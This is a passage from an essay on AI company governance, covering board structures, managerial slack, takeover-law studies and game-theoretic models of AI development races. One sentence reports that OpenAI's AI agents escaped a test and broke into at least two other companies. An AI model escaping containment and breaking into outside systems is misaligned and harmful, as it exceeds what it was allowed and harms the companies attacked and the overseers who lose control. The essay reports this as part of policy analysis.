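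Fried and Reiter base this mainly on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and took control of its finances and operations, but left its social mission and brand integrity to an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not dismiss them. The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on.

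In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of the businessman who sold its ice cream in Israel, because he also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him the rights he needed to continue the sales indefinitely, even though the directors had tried to end them.

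Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in 2025. Their new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. Some former directors have challenged these changes in court.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and investors were worried about rising commodity prices. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The only other failure in the paper is OpenAI's dismissal and prompt reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. The trust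 that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk have done well with self-appointed leaders, but Fried and Reiter exclude them because they need profits to fund their work. The distinction is fair, though it leaves very few cases.

The Ben & Jerry's case shows more about what limits profit sacrifice. Vermont law gave the directors wide latitude, they used it to spend their owner's money on a cause, and no judge stopped them. But customers, state governments and investors punished Unilever, which then used its control of the business to undo the decision. So people with legal freedom and no financial stake can choose differently from ordinary directors, but they may not be able to make the choice last.

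Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was less exposed to this kind of conflict than OpenAI, largely because Anthropic's investors could end the trustees' control. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, that reassurance is weaker now. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, so they would also lose money if the trustees went too far. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and may care less about the share price than a pension fund would.

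### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its costly precautions offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares might be willing to give up $1,000 to keep the precautions. But her shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she feels little responsibility for the result and sells. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid drop the precautions themselves, to keep the share price high enough to deter bidders. According to Hart and Zingales, directors also drift because they wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholders' wealth.

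The proposed remedies include writing the commitment into the charter, giving founders extra votes and copying the self-perpetuating boards of charitable foundations. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of all three. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general votes.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies have guarded against ordinary shareholders, who were never much of a threat at a private AI company, while the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders". These are employees and technology suppliers who own large stakes and whose work or computing power the company cannot do without. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. A charter that protects directors from lawsuits and elections does nothing to reduce that power.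 The article considers tying staff pay to safety, but it finds safety hard to measure and many of the risks too distant. It concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not rely on companies' private arrangements.

Defenders can answer that protection from shareholders is still worth having, because directors elected by a trust could put the public first and tolerate a fall in the share price. Gadinis sets out this argument but thinks the structure also needs outside monitoring, because people inside a company tend to hide its failures. He also points out that Anthropic's largest customers are businesses such as banks and insurers, which pay for reliability. To that extent, its caution may be good business that needs no special charter to justify it.

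In the ABC News report, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says many people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe that their AI is good for humanity. A director who expects AI to cure diseases may think that releasing a model sooner serves the public benefit. Neither the balancing duty nor OpenAI's stricter rule would then delay the release, even without pressure from investors.

### Whether the law was the obstacle

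OpenAI's earlier history counts against the legal explanation. From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit's directors controlled the business and appear to have had no duty to maximise profit, only a duty to carry out the mission. OpenAI still became one of the most aggressive commercial developers of AI.

Anthropic's directors were also free to keep its promise to pause work on models it considered dangerous. In February 2026 the company said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, and they expect companies without guardians to take up any profitable projects that a company with guardians gives up.

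Anthropic's founders offer some evidence on the other side. In their letter at the front of the prospectus, they write that the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Its charter may have made that decision easier. But the letter is part of an effort to sell shares, and a board with an ordinary duty could probably have justified the same delay on the grounds that it protected the company's reputation.

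The law's effect is hard to isolate at OpenAI and Anthropic because people who already cared about safety chose these structures, so any extra restraint might come from their own wishes. Anthropic also changed who elects its directors, not only what those directors owe. An established company that changed only its directors' duty would provide better evidence. The software company Veeva Systems converted to a PBC in 2021, eight years after listing its shares, but it does not build frontier AI models. Meta and Alphabet have made no such change, and their directors might still feel bound by a duty that directors at OpenAI and Anthropic do not have.

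OpenAI's committee could provide a clearer test by ordering a halt to a lucrative release that the managers wanted. The directors could not lawfully object to the cost. If the company released the model anyway, the reason would have to be the directors' own judgment or pressure from rivals, investors and staff.

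## Managerial slack as room for restraint

A charter can permit directors to give up profit, but a company's leaders also need some practical freedom from owners who would rather keep the money. Economists have studied this freedom for decades, mostly as a problem to solve.

### What owners lose and what managers can spend

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) analyses what happens when one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act for them and make some of the decisions. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. Because managers have aims of their own, shareholders pay for audits, budget limits and other monitoring, and managers pay for guarantees that they will not act against shareholders' interests. Managers still make some decisions that leave shareholders worse off, and Jensen and Meckling call this damage the residual loss. Agency costs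 are the sum of spending on monitoring, spending on guarantees and the residual loss. If these are $20 million, $10 million and $70 million, the agency costs are $100 million.

Managerial slack is a manager's freedom to use some of the company's resources as she likes, which she has because watching her closely is expensive. Jensen and Meckling's examples include office furnishings, charitable gifts, friendly relations with employees and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". Slack doesn't include the auditors' fees, which she can't redirect to a cause she cares about.

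Such things are cheap for managers because they own only part of the company. A manager with 95% of the shares loses 95 cents when she gives away $1 of the company's money. If she owns a fraction *α* of the company and a sacrifice costs the company *k*, she loses *αk*. A founder with 2% of the invented AI developer would lose $60 million on the three-month delay that costs the company $3 billion. She might gladly accept that loss to spare strangers $8 billion of expected harm, but be unwilling to lose the full $3 billion herself.

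Investors can anticipate that a founder will sacrifice profit, and pay less for her company's shares. Suppose the company would be worth $100 billion if she ran it purely for profit, but investors expect her to sacrifice $5 billion. If she sells them 40% of the shares, they will pay $38 billion instead of $40 billion. Her remaining 60% is worth $57 billion, so she has $95 billion in all and bears the full $5 billion cost herself. The investors lose only if she sacrifices more than they expected. Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures may slow it down could have lowered its share price in this way.

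Independent directors, auditors, pay in shares and the threat of a takeover exist partly to reduce slack. They discourage a chief executive from buying a private jet with the company's money, but also from delaying a model for the public's sake. Bill Bratton, reviewing Roe's work for Jotwell in 2022, recalls that people used to worry about agency costs destroying billions of dollars of shareholder value. Yet if owners oppose a sacrifice, managers at a company that eliminated those costs would have no room to make it, even with the legal discretion that Elhauge defends.

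### Giving that owners want

Some sacrifices need no managerial slack because the owners support them. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguish delegated philanthropy, in which a company does good on behalf of investors, customers or employees who are willing to pay for it, from philanthropy that reflects only the wishes of managers or directors. They put responsible conduct that raises long-run profit in a third category.

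Shareholders have a good reason to delegate restraint to an AI company's managers. An investor who dislikes child poverty can collect her dividend and donate it, but no donation will delay a release by three months or recall a model that has already helped someone attack a hospital. If most shareholders would accept their share of the $3 billion cost to prevent the harm, managers who wait are serving them faithfully, and the lost company value is not really an agency cost.

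A shareholder vote on the delay, with its likely cost stated, would help show whether shareholders wanted the restraint or managerial slack allowed it. AI companies rarely hold such votes, and at Anthropic the founders' special share would dominate the result. Investors who bought shares after reading about Anthropic's mission may have wanted restraint, or they may have expected the mission to cost little. So it is hard to say how much of Anthropic's caution depends on slack, but a very expensive delay probably would depend on it.

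### Where slack comes from

Slack has several sources, and AI developers have more of some than of others.

Someone who owns a millionth of a company has little reason to spend weeks studying whether a safety delay was justified. Anthropic gained many such owners when it listed its shares. OpenAI has large investors, such as Microsoft, that have the resources to watch it closely.

Founders' votes protect the leaders of Anthropic and Meta from a hostile takeover. At OpenAI, the foundation's control protects the board more than the chief executive.

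Managers who can pay for a project from past profits don't have to persuade anyone to fund it. Alphabet and Meta can draw on their large advertising businesses. Anthropic's quarterly profit would not have covered the cost of the hypothetical delay.

Investors can't easily tell how much extra testing improves safety, or whether a data centre will pay off in ten years.

Jensen and Meckling add that managers have more freedom when replacing them is costly, particularly if the job requires knowledge specific to the company. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within a week of his dismissal suggests that he had this protection even though he lacked a majority of votes.

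Leading AI developers therefore tend to have plenty of managerial slack from secure control and from technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Independent developers have less slack from spare money. A founder with secure voting control can ignore an investor's complaint about a delay, but the company still has to pay for it.

### What managers did when the law protected them

The best way to learn how managers use slack would be to give it to some companies at random and compare them with the rest. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used American takeover laws as a substitute for such an experiment. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that made a hostile buyer wait three to five years before merging with its target or selling the target's assets, unless the target's board had approved in advance. Buyers often financed takeovers with such sales, so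 the laws made managers safer from hostile bids.

The laws applied according to where a company was incorporated, which was often not where it operated. For example, Delaware's 1988 law protected the managers of a New York factory owned by a Delaware corporation, but not those of a New York factory owned by a California corporation. Both factories faced roughly the same local economy, so the difference in how they changed after the law passed is an estimate of its effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan made many such comparisons using 224,188 observations of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, each covering one plant in one year.

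| Outcome | Estimated change after a law passed |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a company closed or sold a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from an average of 9% |
| Yearly chance that it opened or bought a plant | Down about 2 percentage points, from an average of 6.5% |
| Size of the company | No significant change |
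| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21% |

Plants at the protected companies also fell by more than one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the typical manager wanted a quiet life. Higher wages may have kept peace with the workforce, while closing an old plant or opening a new one would have meant conflict and hard work. Jensen and Meckling had earlier thought that managers' most important conflict with shareholders was probably over effort rather than perks, since a manager with a small stake may avoid profitable ventures that are too much trouble.

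These results suggest that managers spent some of their slack on other people, specifically the people they worked with. The study did not measure pollution or accidents, so it can't show whether they were equally generous to strangers. Managers who prefer a quiet life might be slower to build new models at an AI company, which would look like restraint. But they might also avoid extra testing, because it is hard work, and managers who avoid closing old plants might also avoid withdrawing a dangerous model that customers already use.

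Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, used the same laws but separated industries by how competitive they were. After the laws passed, operating performance fell significantly in non-competitive industries, but they found no significant effect in competitive ones. As in the earlier study, they found signs of a quiet life, including higher wages and input costs where competition was weak.

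The result makes sense if competition was what constrained managers in those industries, since protecting managers from investors does not weaken competition. Roe likewise argues that weak competition makes it easier for executives to follow their consciences or personal interests. If so, a founder's voting control would produce restraint only at a company with profits to spare.

### How far to trust the takeover studies

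Both studies assume that the laws protected managers from hostile takeovers, but legal scholars have disputed this. By the late 1980s a board could already use a poison pill, a plan that lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder buys too large a stake. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) argues that the statutes added little protection because the pill was much more powerful.

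Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, take a middle position, arguing that a law's effect depended on a company's existing defences, the state's other takeover laws and important court decisions. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so they did not receive the protection by chance. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, reran the standard analysis with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the statutes had any consistent effect on companies.

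Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated some of these doubts. They cite an earlier estimate that share prices fell by almost 0.5% on news of this kind of law, which suggests that investors thought the laws mattered. Wages and productivity also did not change noticeably in the year before a law passed, though they might have if a wider economic trend had caused both the laws and the later changes. Still, two of their results are fragile. The rise in production wages lost statistical significance when they compared only companies in states that eventually passed a law, and the fall in return on capital nearly vanished when they let plants of different sizes follow different trends.

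Baker's finding is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers. If the laws barely changed managers' security, the studies would provide little evidence about whether secure managers behave well or badly. The absence of an effect in competitive industries would also be weaker evidence that competition removes slack.

Other evidence suggests that some managers prefer expansion to a quiet life. Giroud and Mueller, in *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, found that companies with weak shareholder control made more acquisitions that destroyed value, again only in non-competitive industries. This fits the common worry that managers will use shareholders' money to build empires. However, the comparison does not rely on a change in law, so the weakly controlled companies may have differed in other ways.

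### Two founders with the same freedom

An AI company's leader could use slack to race. Someone who badly wants to be the first to build a machine more capable than any human may order a data centre far larger than profit can justify, a very expensive equivalent of Jensen and Meckling's oversized computer. The leader may also put money into personal projects. Zuckerberg's control has similarly let Meta spend heavily on ventures that its investors disliked.

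Defenders of founder control can reply that we can learn little from the average manufacturer's manager about people who started a company because they feared what AI might do. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, give this reply some support. They followed top managers as they moved between companies and found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in companies' investment, financing and organisation. So it probably matters who holds power, but that is as much a reason to fear a reckless founder as to hope for a careful one.

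Suppose two founders, Ana and Ben, run identical AI companies. Each owns 2% of the shares but controls a majority of the votes, and each could sacrifice up to $6 billion before running out of money. Ana spends $3 billion on a three-month delay that prevents $8 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Ben spends $6 billion on an unprofitable data centre to release his next model three months early, which adds $24 billion of expected harm. If investors gained control of both companies, they would stop both projects.

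Someone deciding whether founders should have such freedom, without knowing which type they would get, would have to consider both how common each type is and how much damage each can do. If *p* is the chance of getting Ana, the freedom reduces expected harm only if 8*p* > 24(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 75%. If Ben's haste added only $8 billion of harm, *p* would only have to be above 50%.

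Where speed is profitable, Ana gains more from slack than Ben does, because investors will push Ben's company to move quickly whether or not he is in control. He needs slack only to go faster than they would choose, while Ana needs it for her entire delay. If investors already want to go almost as fast as Ben does, taking away both managers' slack would prevent little harm and eliminate Ana's delay altogether. However, Ben's early release might attract some of Ana's customers and so make her delay more expensive.

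In practice, nobody can be sure whether a founder is like Ana or Ben. Anthropic's founders built their company around safety and have pledged most of their equity to others, which makes them more likely to resemble Ana than randomly chosen executives would be. But a founder who sincerely wants safety may still think the best way to achieve it is to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and she would then use her slack much as Ben does. Founders also change their minds and eventually retire.

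A company can reduce its dependence on a founder's character by protecting only decisions to slow down. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can halt a release. That power could give Ana her three months, but it would not help Ben build his data centre. The committee's members would still have to want the delay, and the company would have to survive its cost.

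## Product-market competition as a limit on acting alone

Ana, the careful founder in the last example, could pay for a three-month delay because her company could afford to lose $6 billion. In a fiercely competitive market, it would have had much less to lose. Roe shows why with an imaginary steel industry. For every ton it makes, each mill spends $600 on raw material and $300 on labour, and must pay $100 to the people who supplied its capital. Competition holds the price at $1,000 a ton, so the mill has nothing left over.

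One of the mills then takes on a social programme that costs $50 a ton. If it raises its price to $1,050, its customers buy from other mills. If it keeps charging $1,000, it has to underpay its suppliers, workers or investors, and they can go elsewhere too. The mill might survive until its equipment wears out, but on these numbers it eventually closes. A mill with no rivals could charge $1,120 and earn a rent of $120 a ton, so it could pay for the same programme and keep $70.

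Even a company in a competitive market can get by on less revenue for a while if it has already made its main investments. A mill that has built its furnace will keep selling steel at any price above $900, because it has no other use for the furnace. An AI developer that has trained a model could likewise give up some revenue and still cover the cost of running the model. But it would struggle to pay for the next one, and AI developers replace their models much more often than steelmakers replace furnaces.

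### Which companies have room

Roe concludes that campaigns for a broader corporate purpose succeed more easily where companies earn rents. He thinks rents have risen at large American companies and considers three possible reasons. Competition may have weakened. It may instead have become winner-take-all, with scale, networks of users or better technology giving a few companies most of the market, and high profits until someone displaces them. Or a few big investment funds may now own shares in every company in an industry, and so have little reason to want those companies to compete with each other. Such funds could also press all of the companies to adopt the same code of conduct.

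Most of the evidence Roe collects fits the theory. Banks that faced little competition treated their staff better, and wages in banking fell after deregulation let in new rivals. Between 2005 and 2014, investors campaigned at more than 600 companies for better environmental and social conduct, and were more likely to succeed at companies with a larger market share. These findings are mostly correlations, and good management could make a company both profitable and generous. Some of the generosity may also be self-interested. Roe points out that a company with large rents might give up a third of them to make Congress less likely to take the rest.

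Competition may also reduce what owners want to spend on other people. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that when practices such as child labour and corruption cut costs, competition drives down prices and entrepreneurs' incomes, and poorer entrepreneurs will pay less to behave well. In terms of the four limits described earlier, competition lowers both the competitive limit *C* and the leaders' own willingness *W*. Shleifer suggests that the long-run effect could be the opposite, because competition promotes growth and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. That would not help if the harm were one that a richer society could not undo.

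### A game with two developers

Two equally matched AI developers must each decide whether to release a model now or delay it for three months. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting the accident costs that the companies themselves would bear. The first number in each cell is the first developer's profit.

| | Second developer races | Second developer delays |
|---|---|---|
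| First developer races | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| First developer delays | 2, 8 | 7, 7 |

If the second developer races, the first earns 5 by racing and 2 by delaying. If the second delays, the first earns 8 by racing and 7 by delaying. The first developer therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and the second does the same. Each earns 5, although each would have earned 7 if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could promise each other to delay, but each would profit from breaking the promise, and antitrust law might forbid the agreement anyway.

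Relaxing directors' legal duties would not change any number in this table, but it could change their decisions if they then chose to count harm to outsiders. Suppose the first developer's directors value the harm from their own early release at $4 billion. If the rival races, they now value racing at 1 rather than 5, so they prefer to delay and earn 2. But the rival then earns 8 and can spend far more on its next model. If this happens several times, the first developer becomes too small to matter, like the generous steel mill.

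The result also depends on customers and on how evenly matched the developers are. The next table shows the first developer's profits under different assumptions.

| Situation | If the rival races: race / delay | If the rival delays: race / delay | Profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 / 2 | 8 / 7 | Race |
| Customers pay 2 extra for caution | 5 / 4 | 8 / 9 | Do what the rival does |
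| Customers pay 4 extra for caution | 5 / 6 | 8 / 11 | Delay |
| Large lead | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 | Delay |

If customers pay a premium of more than $3 billion, delay is profitable whatever the rival does. In the last row, the developer is so far ahead that its rival cannot catch up in three months. The developer can wait and avoid an accident without losing customers, and it would win few new ones by hurrying.

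With a premium of $2 billion, each developer wants to wait if it expects the other to wait. Fear of an accident can have the same effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies whose research could cause a disaster that ends both their profits. When that risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by a certain point. If they find out too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until the disaster happens.

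At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed. Their answers don't show which game they are playing, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint delay to a joint race. A more informative question is whether either man would keep going if everyone else had stopped and nobody could see what he was doing.

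The payoffs are open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what they would gain by being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such reactions between two companies that can change speed at any time. They race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk either can happen, depending on what each expects. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can build up a lead before its rival finds out.

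Both of these models assume that disaster hurts the companies only by ending their profits. The companies would therefore treat a danger that fell mostly on other people as a low risk, and they would race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that restraint would be easier for companies that took some of society's losses into account.

### More rivals and better information

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current industry. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a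 disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

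*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

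Halving the enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two ignorant teams but leaves it at 60% for five. This sensitivity to enmity is a reason for caution about the highest figures, which assume an enmity of 1. At that level, coming second is as bad as a disaster, but several AI developers have built large businesses without being first at everything.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and the enmity between teams, *e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of the possible precautions, and a leader that is 1 ahead takes all of them. This information makes the race more dangerous because a leader that can see a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead.

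Adding competitors can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The warning about information from Armstrong and colleagues is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that openness helps, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams choose their safety level once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close has another reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can respond when its rival stops, and seeing the rival stop makes it more willing to stop too. Publishing test scores could therefore make a race worse, while inspecting training runs could make it safer.

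Most recent research concludes that danger increases with the number of rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Under some conditions, the companies in their model race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

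Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a common rule might slow AI development. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

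Competition can also make a sacrifice less useful, as well as less affordable. Gan finds that when one developer alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the world gets much less than the full benefit. The hypothetical delay that spares outsiders $8 billion of expected harm has the same problem. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, much of that harm may happen anyway, and the careful company has lost $3 billion for little benefit.

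Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants, 338 people in the main analysis, chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move paid more but increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. When they explored the data afterwards, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their main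 prediction had failed, another experiment is needed to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings.

### What the developers say

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, explains why the company would rather not pause alone. A slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up. A lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", but would not start the wider discussion that Anthropic wants. The company expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

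This is a weaker claim than Roe's. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would accomplish too little, not that it would ruin the company, and even calls one "achievable immediately". On that account, competition works mainly by making the leaders less willing to make the sacrifice. Critics can reply that a pause by one of the world's most valuable AI companies might alarm governments more than essays would.

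The next month, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints it, 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

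Most employees did not sign. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind division. But the signers included many of the most senior researchers.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he says that pacing AI development as models become more capable is "in everyone's interest". About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a developer can stop on its own for a while when something goes badly wrong, although OpenAI also had its own security and reputation to protect.

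All these witnesses stand to gain from the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because if it is true, nobody can blame a company for racing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in the same week as its June essay. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from looking responsible while assuring investors that it will not stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the rents of established companies.

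That last suspicion fits the July statement less well. A freeze that protected Anthropic's position would hurt companies trying to overtake it, yet Meta's chief scientist also signed. Employees who own shares were also asking for tools that could one day make those shares less valuable. The signers probably believe they are in a race, but we can't learn from their statement how much any of their companies would lose by delaying alone.

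### When competition rewards caution

Some studies find that competition makes companies behave better. Caroline Flammer (2015) found that when the United States cut import tariffs, domestic manufacturers facing more foreign competition acted in more socially responsible ways, apparently to distinguish themselves from their new rivals. Philippe Aghion and co-authors studied patents in the car industry and found that companies whose customers cared more about the environment developed more clean technology, and that this effect was stronger where competition was fiercer.

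These findings are compatible with Roe's theory, which concerns costs that a company can't recover. A carmaker can recover the cost of a cleaner engine if its customers want one. In that case, the version of the two-developer game with a premium for caution applies, and competition encourages each developer to earn the premium.

AI developers' customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that does not leak the bank's files, but much less reason to pay for three months of tests on whether the same model could help a stranger break into a hospital's network. The bank also cannot easily judge whether such tests were any good. Customers are therefore likely to pay the smallest premium for restraint that mainly protects outsiders.

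Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) find in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition need not weaken the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. This challenges the common view that competition erodes morals because suppliers tell themselves that someone else will do the harm if they don't. One possible explanation is that when competition is fierce, a company wins more customers by cutting corners but earns less from each of them. However, competition may lower the standards of nonprofits and highly ethical suppliers. This exception may apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to hold the companies to higher standards than usual.

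Anthropic's leaders have long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a developer adopts a safety practice, customers and talented staff reward it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. This is probably the best example of the idea working, although governments were also asking companies for such policies.

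If every company copies a safety practice, the disadvantage that Roe describes disappears because they all bear the cost. But rivals are most likely to copy practices that are cheap or popular with customers, and publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a release by three months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and warned that companies that delay releases for more testing could lose market share to less cautious competitors. Standards can also fall as rivals catch up. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do, and Amodei has called for legislation that would bind every developer.

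### Whether AI developers have profit to spare

If Roe is right, how far an AI developer can restrain itself alone depends on whether it earns rents. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to a little over $7 billion a year. If the investors who put in $65 billion in May want a 10% return, they alone need $6.5 billion a year. By this rough test, Anthropic now earns little or no rent.

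The test may understate a developer's room for restraint, because operating profit is what remains after research spending. A developer could be earning a great deal from its existing models and spending it on the next ones. It is hard to say how much of that research is needed to stay in business and how much is a choice to race. If a developer that cut its research by a third would lose most of its customers within a year, the money is not really available for restraint.

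Investors evidently expect rents later. The May valuation was about 130 times Anthropic's annual profit at its third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if they expect profits to grow much larger. A company that has already won a winner-take-all market has room to be careful, but one that is still competing may lose years of high profits if a delay makes it fall behind. The prospect of rents therefore makes restraint more expensive for a company that is still competing. In Gan's main scenario, this contest for a future prize accounts for about 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing.

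A developer with a long lead could wait and still be ahead, but leads may be shrinking. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after the three-month delay, while one with a six-week lead would be behind for the second half of it.

Unlike Alphabet and Meta, Anthropic has no advertising business to fall back on. But it raised $65 billion in May, more than 20 times the cost of a $3 billion delay, so one such delay would not put it out of business. Its investors are hoping for very large profits, though, and they might not provide more money if the company kept letting its rivals get ahead.

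## How the stock market has disciplined spending at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet earn far more than Anthropic, and their shareholders cannot vote out the people in charge. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority at Alphabet, its parent company. Investors who dislike these leaders' decisions can do little except sell, which lowers the share price. If a lower price alone can change the leaders' plans, investors could also stop a careful founder like Ana from delaying a model, despite her votes. Many investors dislike the two companies' huge spending on AI, so it offers a rough test of whether a lower share price is enough.

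### How a falling share price reaches a founder

A fall in the share price can hurt a company's leaders in several ways, even though it doesn't reduce the company's cash.

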